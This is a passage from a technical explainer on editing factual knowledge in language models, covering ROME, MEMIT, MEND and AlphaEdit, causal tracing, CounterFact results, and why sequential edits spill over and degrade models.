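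The formula doesn't depend on the assumption that training solved a least-squares problem in every MLP layer. That assumption is doubtful, since training minimises errors in predicting the next token. If $V$ is defined as the current outputs of $W$, so that $V = WK$, then $W$ fits perfectly, and $W'$ is the matrix that satisfies the constraint while changing the outputs for ordinary keys as little as possible in total. In *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) write the preserving half of the problem this way, as a penalty on what the update adds to the output for each ordinary key.

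### A two-dimensional example

Imagine a matrix that stores only two facts. The key for the Eiffel Tower is $(1, 0)$ and the key for the Colosseum is $(0, 1)$. The value $(1, 0)$ makes the model answer "Paris", and $(0, 1)$ makes it answer "Rome". The identity matrix then stores both facts correctly:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If ordinary text produces each key once, $C$ is also the identity. To move the tower to Rome, take $k_* = (1, 0)$ and $v_* = (0, 1)$. The matrix currently returns $(1, 0)$ for the tower, so

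$$r = (0, 1) - (1, 0) = (-1, 1)$$

In words, the update has to take away "Paris" and add "Rome". Because $C$ is the identity, the read direction is $k_*$ itself and the denominator is 1. The new matrix is

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by the tower's key, $(1, 0)$, now gives $(0, 1)$, the value for Rome. Multiplying it by the Colosseum's key, $(0, 1)$, still gives $(0, 1)$. The edit doesn't affect the Colosseum because the two keys are at right angles, which keys in a real model seldom are.

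### Thousands of edits at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) found in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* that it worked well in GPT-J for up to 10 successive edits but began to degrade at 32. Their method, MEMIT, inserts a batch of facts together and spreads the change across several layers.

Within a single layer, MEMIT drops the exact constraint. It looks for the matrix with the smallest total squared error over the old pairs and the new ones. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and those of $V_1$ the new values, the change to the matrix is

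$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

Each column of $R$ is the gap for one fact, like $r$ in ROME. The matrix $C_0$ is $\lambda$ times the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary keys, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the old pairs relative to the new ones. For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 15,000. Raising $\lambda$ kept the model closer to its original behaviour but made more of the edits fail.

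*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, in which ROME must store the new pair exactly and MEMIT only approximately. The difference is easy to see for a single edit, where the batch formula reduces to

$$W' = W + \frac{r\,(C_0^{-1}k_*)^\top}{1 + k_*^\top C_0^{-1} k_*}$$

The only change is the 1 in the denominator. In the tower example, with $C_0$ equal to the identity, the denominator becomes 2 and the edited matrix returns $(0.5, 0.5)$, halfway between Paris and Rome. ROME's exact constraint may be why it generalised better to rewordings when Meng and colleagues compared the two methods on small numbers of edits, though its locality was slightly lower.

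MEMIT can afford to fall short in one layer because others make up the difference. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it first searches for the change to the residual stream at layer 8, at the subject's last token, that would make the model give the new answer. It then works upwards from layer 3:

1. Layer 3 receives one-sixth of the required change as its target, and the batch formula updates its matrix for all the facts at once.
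2. MEMIT runs the edited model again, because the change to layer 3 has altered what the later layers receive, and measures how far layer 8 still is from its target.
3. Layer 4 receives one-fifth of the remaining gap, layer 5 one-quarter of what is left after that, and so on. Layer 8 receives all that remains.

Meng and colleagues spread the edits across several layers because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes were more robust. In their own comparison, reliability, generality and locality all improved when they edited more of these layers.

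### CounterFact and the original scores

Both papers relied on CounterFact for their main tests. Meng and colleagues built it because the existing question-answering benchmark, zsRE, tested locality with randomly chosen facts, which an edit rarely disturbs. They took true facts from ParaRel, a collection with several hand-written phrasings for each relation, and replaced each object with another that occurs with the same relation. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, and its parts show what the dataset tests:

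- The edit prompt is "The headquarters of Gazi University is in".
- Two rewordings test generality, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in". In some records an unrelated sentence comes first, so the model has to cope with a distraction as well.
- Ten prompts test locality, here by asking about other organisations based in Ankara, such as the airline AnadoluJet.
- Open-ended prompts, such as "The headquarters of Gazi University is surrounded by restaurants including", test whether the new fact affects longer texts. One automatic score compares these texts with Wikipedia articles on things that really are in Glasgow, and another falls when the model repeats itself.

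The overall score is the harmonic mean of reliability, generality and locality, which is low if any of the three is low. The main results, in per cent, were:

| Method | Model | Edits in the model | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Locality before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 1 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 78.1 |
| ROME | GPT-J | 1 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 83.0 |
| ROME | GPT-J | 10,000, one by one | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 83.5 |
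| MEMIT | GPT-J | 10,000, one batch | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 83.5 |
| MEMIT | GPT-NeoX | 10,000, one batch | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 81.6 |

The single-edit rows are averages over 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. GPT-NeoX has 20 billion parameters. CounterFact scores depend only on which of two objects is more probable, so ROME's scores of about 50% after 10,000 edits are no better than chance.

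Plain fine-tuning of one GPT-J layer on the same 10,000 facts reached 99.4% reliability, but locality fell to 46.9% and the model could no longer write usable text. MEMIT left the repetition score almost unchanged. It also worked on true facts. Meng and colleagues used it to teach GPT-J the results of the November 2022 elections in the United States, with 100% reliability and 94% generality. In another test, they inserted the constellations of 289 stars, and accuracy rose from 53% to 86%. It is a little surprising that accuracy wasn't higher on facts they had just inserted.

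Fifteen volunteers compared text from GPT-2 XL after ROME edits with text from the same model after a form of fine-tuning that limits how far each weight can move. They were 1.8 times more likely to judge ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they tended to find it less fluent. The automatic repetition scores did not show this difference in fluency, since they were nearly equal for the two methods.

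These results date from 2022, and later tests have been less favourable. In *EvoEdit*, Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) applied edits to Llama-3-8B in sequence. On CounterFact, reliability was 64.4% for ROME and 65.7% for MEMIT, with locality near 50% for both. On zsRE, reliability was 2.0% for ROME and 34.6% for MEMIT. So MEMIT's high scores for a single large batch don't carry over to sequential editing. MEMIT is still a standard point of comparison, and Chen and colleagues built their 2026 method on it. They kept its update formula and changed only the search for the target vector, pushing as many of the vector's entries as possible towards no change.

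### MEND: learning how to edit

ROME derives its update from a theory of what the matrix does. An earlier method, MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), instead trains a second network to produce the update. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues introduced it in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021).

MEND starts from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use. For one weight matrix and one token, this gradient is a rank-one matrix, $\delta u^\top$, where $u$ is the weight matrix's input and $\delta$ is the gradient of the error with respect to its output. A small editor network takes $u$ and $\delta$ and adjusts them to $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$. The edit sums $\tilde\delta\,\tilde u^\top$ over the tokens and subtracts a multiple of the result from the weight matrix. Working with the two vectors keeps the editor small. For a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix, it handles 20,000 numbers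 per token instead of 100 million.

The editor learns from a large set of practice edits. Each comes with a reworded prompt, for which the model should give the new answer, and a random prompt, for which a KL penalty discourages any change to its output. Training takes less than a day on one GPU, even for models with more than ten billion parameters, and each edit then takes about a tenth of a second.

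Mitchell and colleagues tested MEND by editing GPT-J to give a new ten-token continuation of a Wikipedia passage, and they report 88% success across the original and shortened prompts. MEND did less well on CounterFact. When Meng and colleagues applied it to GPT-J, reliability was 97.4%, but generality and locality were both about 54%. Training an editor for GPT-2 XL on CounterFact raised generality to 97.0% but cut locality to 5.5%. The low locality may be partly due to the random prompts in MEND's training, which seldom resemble the fact being edited. In one example from Mitchell and colleagues, a small model edited to correct the name of Mexico's president gave the same name for the vice-president.

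MEND is also less reliable when making many edits at once, because it adds the separate updates together. In BART-base, a 139-million-parameter model, its success rate fell from 98% for one edit to 67% for 125 edits. ROME and MEMIT need no practice edits, but they depend more on a particular account of where the model stores facts and how it retrieves them.

### What the method takes for granted

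ROME assumes that the fact sits in an MLP matrix. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. In support, they report that fine-tuning attention weights in a late layer of GPT-2 XL taught the model to repeat the new fact for the original prompt but not for rewordings. But the algebra needs only a matrix with inputs and outputs. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same update to three different matrices in Mamba, a language model with neither attention nor separate MLP layers. So being able to write a new answer into a matrix is weak evidence that the matrix held the old one.

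The method also assumes that the model looks up the fact by its subject, at the last token of the subject's name. This is usually right for GPT-2 XL, but Meng and colleagues show exceptions. The decisive token is "Windows" when the model retrieves the maker of Windows Media Player, and "Mitsubishi" when it retrieves the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric. An edit attached to "Player" or "Electric" may therefore be in the wrong place. Because the key contains no relation, the new value also replaces whatever the layer contributed to other facts about the tower. The KL penalty protects those facts only indirectly, through a single prompt.

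Finally, ROME relies on the assumption that a fact can be overwritten without finding out how the model stored it. This is harmless in the two-dimensional example, because the matrix is the whole memory and $r$ cancels the old value exactly. In a real model, $r$ cancels only what one matrix returned for one key, so $v_*$ has to outweigh any support for "Paris" from other layers. MEMIT changes more layers, but it also searches only for a state that produces the new answer. Neither paper tested whether the old fact was still somewhere in the weights after the edit, and CounterFact's scores can't distinguish a fact that has been removed from one that is still stored but outweighed by the new answer.

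## Whether knowing where a fact sits tells you where to edit

The reasoning behind using causal tracing to choose ROME's layer is that a fact should be edited where the model stores it. This combines three claims that need separate evidence: that the model's answer depends on a certain place in the network, that an edit at that place works, and that an edit there changes only the intended fact.

### Causal tracing step by step

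Causal tracing runs the model several times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves the vector at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. Meng and colleagues used noise three times as large as the typical spread of the model's token vectors. The model can no longer identify the subject clearly and usually gives a wrong answer.
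3. In a restoration run, the researcher adds the noise again but overwrites the vector at one token and one layer with its clean version. The rest of the network continues from there. Repeating this for every token and layer shows which vectors bring the answer back.

If $P(o)$, $P_*(o)$ and $P_{*,h}(o)$ are the probabilities of the correct answer in these three runs, then

$$\text{total effect} = P(o) - P_*(o), \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h}(o) - P_*(o)$$

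In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one vector raised it to 0.462, that vector's indirect effect would be 0.461, half of the drop.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. On average, the noise lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of them. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there. Restoring only the MLP contributions at the subject's last token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

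A vector at layer 15 contains everything the earlier layers have added, so restoring the answer with it doesn't show which weights supplied the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore restored vectors at the subject's last token while holding the MLP layers at that position in their corrupted state. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers mostly kept it. So the early vectors had helped only because middle MLP layers later processed them. This is good evidence that recall depends on those layers, at least on average.

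"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded that middle MLP layers store facts and retrieve them at the subject's last token. To confirm this, the paper tested ROME at many combinations of layer and token. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and generality peaked at layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest effects. The paper presents these results as evidence for its account of where and how GPT-2 XL stores facts.

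### Comparing the trace and the edit fact by fact

The match between tracing and editing was between averages, which could both peak in the middle layers even if tracing a particular fact did not help predict where an edit to it would succeed. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts edit success for individual facts, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly.

For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at each layer, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and dividing by the total effect, so that 1 means full recovery. They then used ROME to insert a false object at each of nine layers, from the first to the last of GPT-J's 28, and scored the edit by

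$$\frac{P'(o^*) - P(o^*)}{1 - P(o^*)}$$

where $P(o^*)$ and $P'(o^*)$ are the new object's probabilities before and after the edit. The score is the share of the possible increase that the edit achieved.

Many facts in GPT-J appeared to sit outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but ROME could still change them. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

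Most of the variance behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from failures at layer 28, the last layer tested, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every other tested layer. Nearly every edit at those other layers succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to predict. The results for generality are more informative because the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, leaving much more for tracing to explain. Tracing added just 2.4 percentage points.

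Hase and colleagues also considered whether facts are spread so widely that any layer contains part of them. They repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing still added only 0.2 points. The overall result also held for GPT-2 XL, for the zsRE questions and for a different localisation method that sets activations to zero.

Inserting a false fact may be the wrong task for this comparison, since tracing measures what restores a true one. They therefore tried four variants of the task, using ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one or five layers. The table uses their example, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". Its last column gives the most that tracing added for any of the four editing methods.

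| Task | Goal of the edit | Variance added by tracing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Answer "Sweden" | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer the model gave when the subject was noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" even when the subject is noisy | 3.2 |

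The largest gain came from fact forcing, which copies the conditions of causal tracing and has little practical use. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early or middle MLP layer works better than using causal tracing to choose the layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit in one layer can then override what several others contribute, as the Elon Musk edit in GPT-2 XL seemed to do. If any middle MLP layer could store any fact, as Meng and colleagues had conjectured, a successful edit at layer 18 doesn't show that the original fact was stored there.

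Causal tracing still seems to have been useful for choosing the token, because ROME works best at the end of the subject's name. But Hase and colleagues point out that nobody had yet tested this for individual facts. Their study covers short English prompts and two models with at most six billion parameters.

More recent case studies suggest that the trace may not even identify one layer consistently. In GPT-2 XL, Benz and colleagues traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in", and to layer 12 with a third wording. The first two prompts are identical up to "Tower", so the model computes the same vectors for the name in both. The difference between layers 16 and 20 must come from the random noise or from what the model does after the name, and neither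 would mean that the fact is stored in a different layer. They tried only a handful of prompts and call the result inconclusive.

### An edit that depends on the name

Thibodeau found that the Rome edit works only when the prompt names the tower, which also limits what a successful edit can show about storage. In another test, he edited the model to change the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. When the prompt identified her by one of her films instead of by name, the model still answered "French".

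The edits also did not affect words according to their meaning. Editing the model's answer about where "cheese" comes from had no effect on its answer for the French word "fromage", but sometimes changed its answer for "cheddar", "feta" or "gouda". Thibodeau suspected that ROME changes whatever lies close to the edited key in the model's internal space. This would explain both results, though he warned that the results varied with the prompt.

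After an edit, the model can still retrieve the old fact through other pathways, so a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored only in the place that was edited.

### Successful edits can create a new mechanism

An edit may work through a route that the unedited model never used. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen with activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another.

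Suppose prompt A is about the Eiffel Tower and prompt B about the Colosseum. Patching along a single direction $v$, a vector of length 1, changes B's activation to

$$a_B' = a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\, v$$

If the answer to B becomes "Paris", that does not show that $v$ encodes the landmark's location. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons. Its output matrix gives the first neuron zero weight, and the second neuron would promote "Paris" if it were active. The activations are $a_A = (4, 0)$ and $a_B = (0, 0)$, so the first neuron distinguishes the two landmarks without affecting the output, and the second is inactive for both.

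Patching along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $a_B' = (2, 2)$. The second neuron is now active, so the layer promotes "Paris", which it did not do for either original prompt. Copying A's whole activation into B would have no effect, because the output matrix multiplies the 4 by zero. Patching along $v$ works only because $v$ combines a neuron that responds to the landmark with an unrelated one that can change the answer.

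Makelov and colleagues call the second part a dormant pathway. MLP layers have many directions that could serve as the first part. In GPT-2 XL, an MLP layer's output matrix turns 6,400 numbers into 1,600, so at least 4,800 independent directions in its input have no effect on its output.

They also show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one change to the weights. An update like ROME's can therefore connect a signal that identifies the Eiffel Tower to an output that promotes "Rome", even if the matrix didn't store the tower's location. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing found little sign of them.

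Such an illusion is possible, but successful interventions can still be informative. Makelov and colleagues found a direction that did encode the relevant information in a task where a model must choose which of two names completes a sentence. They confirmed this with experiments on how other parts of the network produced and used that direction, which is stronger evidence than a change in the final answer.

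Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give an example of how little a successful intervention can reveal about where a behavior is located. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, so their result concerns the general inference from successful edits to location, not single facts. An earlier method had selected 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads because simple classifiers could tell true answers from false ones using those heads' outputs. Adding fixed vectors to these heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looked like good evidence that the selected heads had a special role in truthfulness.

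Wang and Veitch then used gradient descent to search for the best possible change at each set of heads. With these optimised changes, random sets often did as well as the selected one, and about as well as changing all the heads. They also tried 24 heads one at a time, and five were each enough alone. None of the five had looked promising in the classifiers' results. ROME also uses gradient descent to find its new value, so its success at a given layer may be due more to the search than to the layer.

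### Editing where the model looks the fact up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that localisation can help if it identifies the right stage of recall. They distinguish output tracing, which includes causal tracing and ranks parts of the model by their effect on the final answer, from a search for the MLP layers that look up a subject's attributes. They expected output tracing to favour the parts that extract an answer in a particular format, so that other prompts could still extract the old attribute after those parts were edited.

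Their main dataset contained 1,567 athletes, each from one of three sports. They trained classifiers, called probes, to read the sport from the activations after each layer, and selected the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B, and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They then fine-tuned only the selected layers to make the model assign 16 or 64 athletes to a wrong sport. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of parameters in parts of the model chosen by output tracing or at random. In every case, the training also penalised errors on the remaining athletes and on ordinary text.

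On the prompt used for training, all the choices did about equally well, which agrees with the results of Hase and colleagues. The differences appeared in harder tests:

- When the question became multiple choice, models with edited lookup layers gave the new sport more often than any others, by a margin of more than 40%.
- Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.
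- After edits guided by output tracing, probes on the early layers could still read the old sport almost perfectly.

The probe result is partly circular, because the researchers had used probes to choose the lookup layers. The other two tests are more convincing, but they show more clearly that the layers picked by causal tracing were a poor choice than that finding the lookup layers is necessary. In a related experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the models to forget the sport of every basketball player. On multiple-choice questions, the models still chose basketball 84.9% of the time after training guided by causal tracing, compared with 11.0% after training the lookup layers and 19.6% after training the whole model, which requires no localisation. In the retraining test on individual athletes, training the whole model or randomly chosen parts was also competitive with training the lookup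 layers.

The evidence from CounterFact is weaker. Edits to the lookup layers did best on multiple-choice questions, but retraining recovered at most 7% of the old answers whichever parts had been edited, so this test could hardly separate the methods. The parts chosen by causal tracing also included 36% of the parameters in the lookup layers.

These findings are compatible with the earlier ones because the two groups measured different outcomes. Hase and colleagues measured whether the new answer becomes probable, and a strong enough edit can achieve this almost anywhere. Guo and colleagues also tested whether the old answer remains available in another format or after retraining, and for that outcome the location of the edit does seem to matter. Even the fact-erasure variant doesn't settle this, because it only makes the old answer less probable, and an edit can do that by blocking the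 answer's extraction.

### Whether the right place makes an edit narrow

The claim that an edit in the right place changes only the intended fact has much less support. When Hase and colleagues tried to predict how much ROME changed the answers about neighbouring subjects, the layer explained 1.1% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 1.5%.

The best layer to edit also depended on which kind of damage they measured. They had the original GPT-J write short descriptions of each subject, then tested how well the edited model predicted that text. Editing later layers generally did less harm by this measure, but editing earlier layers gave better results on most of their other measures. No single layer was best both for inserting the new fact and for preserving the model's other knowledge of the subject.

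Guo and colleagues found slightly less spillover onto neighbouring CounterFact subjects when they edited the lookup layers. But for a set of 16 facts, those layers contained about 1.1 billion parameters, which the model also uses for many other facts. In a separate test, they restricted the change further by setting selected weights to zero. The version they analysed in detail removed about six million weights, and they found no significant differences between the localisation methods on neighbouring subjects. At this scale, localisation identifies a stage of processing that many facts share, so keeping an edit narrow must depend mainly on how the weights are changed.

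## Why one edit disturbs other knowledge, and updates designed to prevent it

Changing an MLP layer's output matrix $W$ to store a new value for the Eiffel Tower also changes what the matrix returns for other subjects, because their keys are multiplied by the same weights. The ROME formula gives the exact size of these changes.

### The side effect of a rank-one edit

Let $k$ be the key of some other subject. Multiplying it by the edited matrix and by the original one, and taking the difference, gives

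$$W'k - Wk = p(k_*, k)\, r, \qquad p(k_*, k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The vector $r$ is the change the edit makes to the tower's output, and $p(k_*, k)$ measures how much the two keys overlap. The edited key has $p = 1$, so it receives the full change. A key with $p = 0$ keeps its old output, but a key with $p = 0.3$ receives 30% of a change unrelated to it.

In the two-dimensional example, $C$ was the identity, the tower's key was $k_* = (1, 0)$, and $r = (-1, 1)$ removed "Paris" and added "Rome". The Colosseum's key, $(0, 1)$, has no overlap with the tower's, so its output stayed the same. Suppose a third key, $(0.6, 0.8)$, belongs to the name "Pantheon", which refers to a building in each city. The original matrix returned $(0.6, 0.8)$ for this key, which gives some support to both answers. The key's overlap with the tower's is 0.6, so the edit shifts its output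 by $0.6r = (-0.6, 0.6)$, to $(0, 1.4)$. The edit was meant to change only the tower's location, but it also removes all support for a Pantheon in Paris.

### How much keys overlap in real models

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, calculated $p$ for every pair among 128 subjects from CounterFact, in all layers of 11 models with up to 13 billion parameters. If the keys never overlapped, $p$ would be zero for every pair of different subjects, but every layer of every model contained pairs with nonzero values. Most values were close to zero and a few were very large, so a single edit should hardly affect most subjects but badly affect a few, which randomly chosen test facts will often miss.

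Their most striking case is a pair of Russian writers, Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. In the first layer of GPT-J and three GPT-2 models, $p$ for this pair was above 0.95, and editing that layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French also changed Bukovsky's. In GPT-J, $p$ was 1.00 for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". Similar spelling is a more likely explanation than the one Hu and colleagues suggest, which is that the model treats such pairs as closely related knowledge. The key comes from the last token of the name, and GPT-J's first MLP layer runs in parallel with the first attention layer, so it has no information about earlier tokens. Both surnames probably end in the same token, as do both version numbers. ROME and MEMIT edit later layers, where the key also reflects the rest of the name. But Hu and colleagues found more overlap in later layers than in early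 ones, so later layers are not safer in general.

The matrix $C^{-1}$ in the formula seems to help. Using it amounts to comparing the keys after whitening, a rescaling that makes ordinary keys vary equally in every direction. In Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90 degrees, but those between raw keys did not.

Within a model family, overlap fell as the models got larger, which suggests that larger models should be easier to edit. But the Llama-2 models had more overlap than smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models. This may explain why, in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B scored close to zero on general tasks after 300 MEMIT edits, while the much smaller GPT-2 XL did about as well as before.

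Hu and colleagues call all overlap between keys "knowledge superposition", which is broader than superposition in the sense of storing more features than there are dimensions. Two keys can also overlap because their subjects share a feature, such as being a Russian writer, and would overlap even in a network with a separate dimension for every feature. A high $p$ therefore means that an edit will spill over, but superposition may not be the cause.

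### How the errors add up

After $n$ edits, the output for an unedited key $k$ has moved by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_i, k)\, r_i$$

where $k_i$ and $r_i$ belong to the $i$-th edit. For a fact that was itself edited, only the later edits count, so the oldest edits suffer most. Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason why editing a model over and over fails.

Overlap explains why errors appear, but it doesn't fully explain why models collapse suddenly. Ma and colleagues added up the updates from sequential editing of Llama-2-7B and measured the largest singular value of the total, which is the most that the combined updates can stretch any input. With MEMIT, this value rose from 7.5 after 10 edits to 23.4 after 100. It only tripled with ten times as many edits, so the updates were far from all pointing in the same direction. It then jumped to 935 after 200 edits.

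A feedback loop could produce such a jump. The gap that each edit closes, $r_n = v_n - W_{n-1}k_n$, depends on the matrix left by earlier edits. If those edits have made the matrix's outputs larger or more erratic, the next edit needs a bigger correction, which disturbs the matrix further.

The Frobenius norm of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is a simple measure of this growth. When $C$ is the identity, expanding the square for one ROME edit gives

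$$\|W'\|^2 = \|W\|^2 + \frac{\|v_*\|^2 - \|Wk_*\|^2}{\|k_*\|^2}$$

The matrix's norm therefore grows whenever the new value is longer than the one it replaces. In the tower example both values have length 1, so the squared norm stays at 2. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) predicts that the squared norm grows exponentially over long sequences of edits, under assumptions about how the lengths of old and new values scale. The measured norms fit this prediction.

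Real edits tend to make the matrix grow. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. The norms of the edited matrices grew to more than ten times their original size with MEMIT and twice their original size with AlphaEdit, a method designed to protect other knowledge. The norm rose with every edit.

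This growth can give the edited layers too much influence, because the residual stream is a sum of all the layers' contributions. Gupta and colleagues compared the lengths of the vectors that each attention and MLP layer adds to it. The MLP in layer 8 supplied about 1% of the total before editing, 7% after the AlphaEdit edits and almost 40% after the MEMIT edits. With MEMIT, the five edited layers together supplied 85%. They call this "importance hacking", meaning that the edits succeed partly because the edited layers outweigh the rest of the network, which the model needs for everything else.

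This may not happen in every model. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) also reports that the edited matrices in GPT-2 XL kept growing with all four editing methods it covers, but that the average norm of the activations fell after editing. The two sets of measurements may cover different activations, so they don't necessarily conflict.

Gupta and colleagues also found that the search for a new value goes further than necessary. Llama-3-8B gave facts from its original training an average probability of 0.49, but after edits with a batch version of ROME, it gave the new facts 0.99. Their method, ENCORE, modifies MEMIT by stopping the search once the new object is the most probable answer in every context and by adding a penalty on the distance between the edited and original matrices. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, ENCORE had 88.8% reliability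 and 60.1% locality, compared with 49.7% and 51.3% for plain MEMIT. The penalty accounted for most of the gain in reliability but did not reduce repetition in the model's text. Early stopping greatly reduced that repetition.

A method can also limit the norm's growth by accounting for its earlier edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) derives upper bounds on the norm for several kinds of sequential editing, assuming that the edited keys spread over all directions. When the update formula includes the keys of all earlier edits, its inverse matrix shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/s$ at step $s$, so later edits can add less and less to the norm.

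However, a stable norm doesn't guarantee that other facts survive. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* proposes multiplying $W$ by orthogonal matrices instead of adding updates to it. These matrices rotate the outputs of $W$ without changing their lengths. A series of random rotations left the norm almost unchanged, as expected, but random rotations would also change the direction of every value, so the model would lose its stored facts. Controlling the norm may prevent collapse, but a precise edit also has to avoid affecting particular keys.

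### AlphaEdit: moving the update away from protected keys

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to prevent the side effect. Its updates respond only to input directions that the protected keys don't use, so they cannot change the outputs for those keys.

Suppose someone wants to edit the tower while protecting the Pantheon, whose key is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. The matrix $P = I - uu^\top$ removes the part of any vector that lies along $u$. Applied to the tower's key, it gives

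$$Pk_* = (1, 0) - 0.6\,(0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.64,\ -0.48)$$

which is at right angles to $u$. Scaling the update so that the tower still receives exactly one copy of $r$ leads to

$$W' = W + \frac{r\,(0.8,\ -0.6)}{0.8}$$

where $(0.8, -0.6)$ is a row vector. The tower's output moves by $r$ and the Pantheon's stays the same. But the update is 1.25 times as large as before, since it can use only part of the tower's key. It also shifts the output for $(0, 1)$ by $-0.75r$, from $(0, 1)$ to $(0.75, 0.25)$. The Colosseum, which the original edit left alone, is now mostly in Paris. The damage has moved from the protected key to the unprotected one.

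A two-dimensional space has little room to avoid this, while a real MLP layer has thousands of dimensions. To estimate which of them matter, Fang and colleagues collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix $K_0$. They then split the space of keys into the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$, which are directions at right angles to each other. The eigenvalue of each direction measures how strongly the sampled keys use it. Let the columns of $\hat U$ be the directions that they don't use at all. The projection is $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$, and replacing an update $\Delta$ by $\Delta P$ gives

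$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

In practice, such directions hardly exist. In GPT-2 XL a key has 6,400 entries, and 100,000 keys will normally make some use of every direction. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as free if its eigenvalue is at most $\tau = 10^{-2}$. This turns the equation into a bound:

$$\|\Delta P K_0\|^2 \le \tau\, \|\Delta P\|^2$$

The left side is the total squared change in the outputs for the sampled keys. It is small if those keys have only small components along the input directions the update acts on, or if the update is small.

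AlphaEdit also penalises the size of the update and any change to the keys of earlier edits, which form a matrix $K_p$. For a batch of new keys $K_1$ with gaps $R$, its solution is

$$\Delta P = R K_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

The identity matrix $I$, which comes from the penalty on size, makes each edit fall short of its target. For the tower, with the Pantheon protected and no earlier edits, the formula achieves $0.64/1.64$, or 39%, of the required change. The shortfall is smaller when keys are longer.

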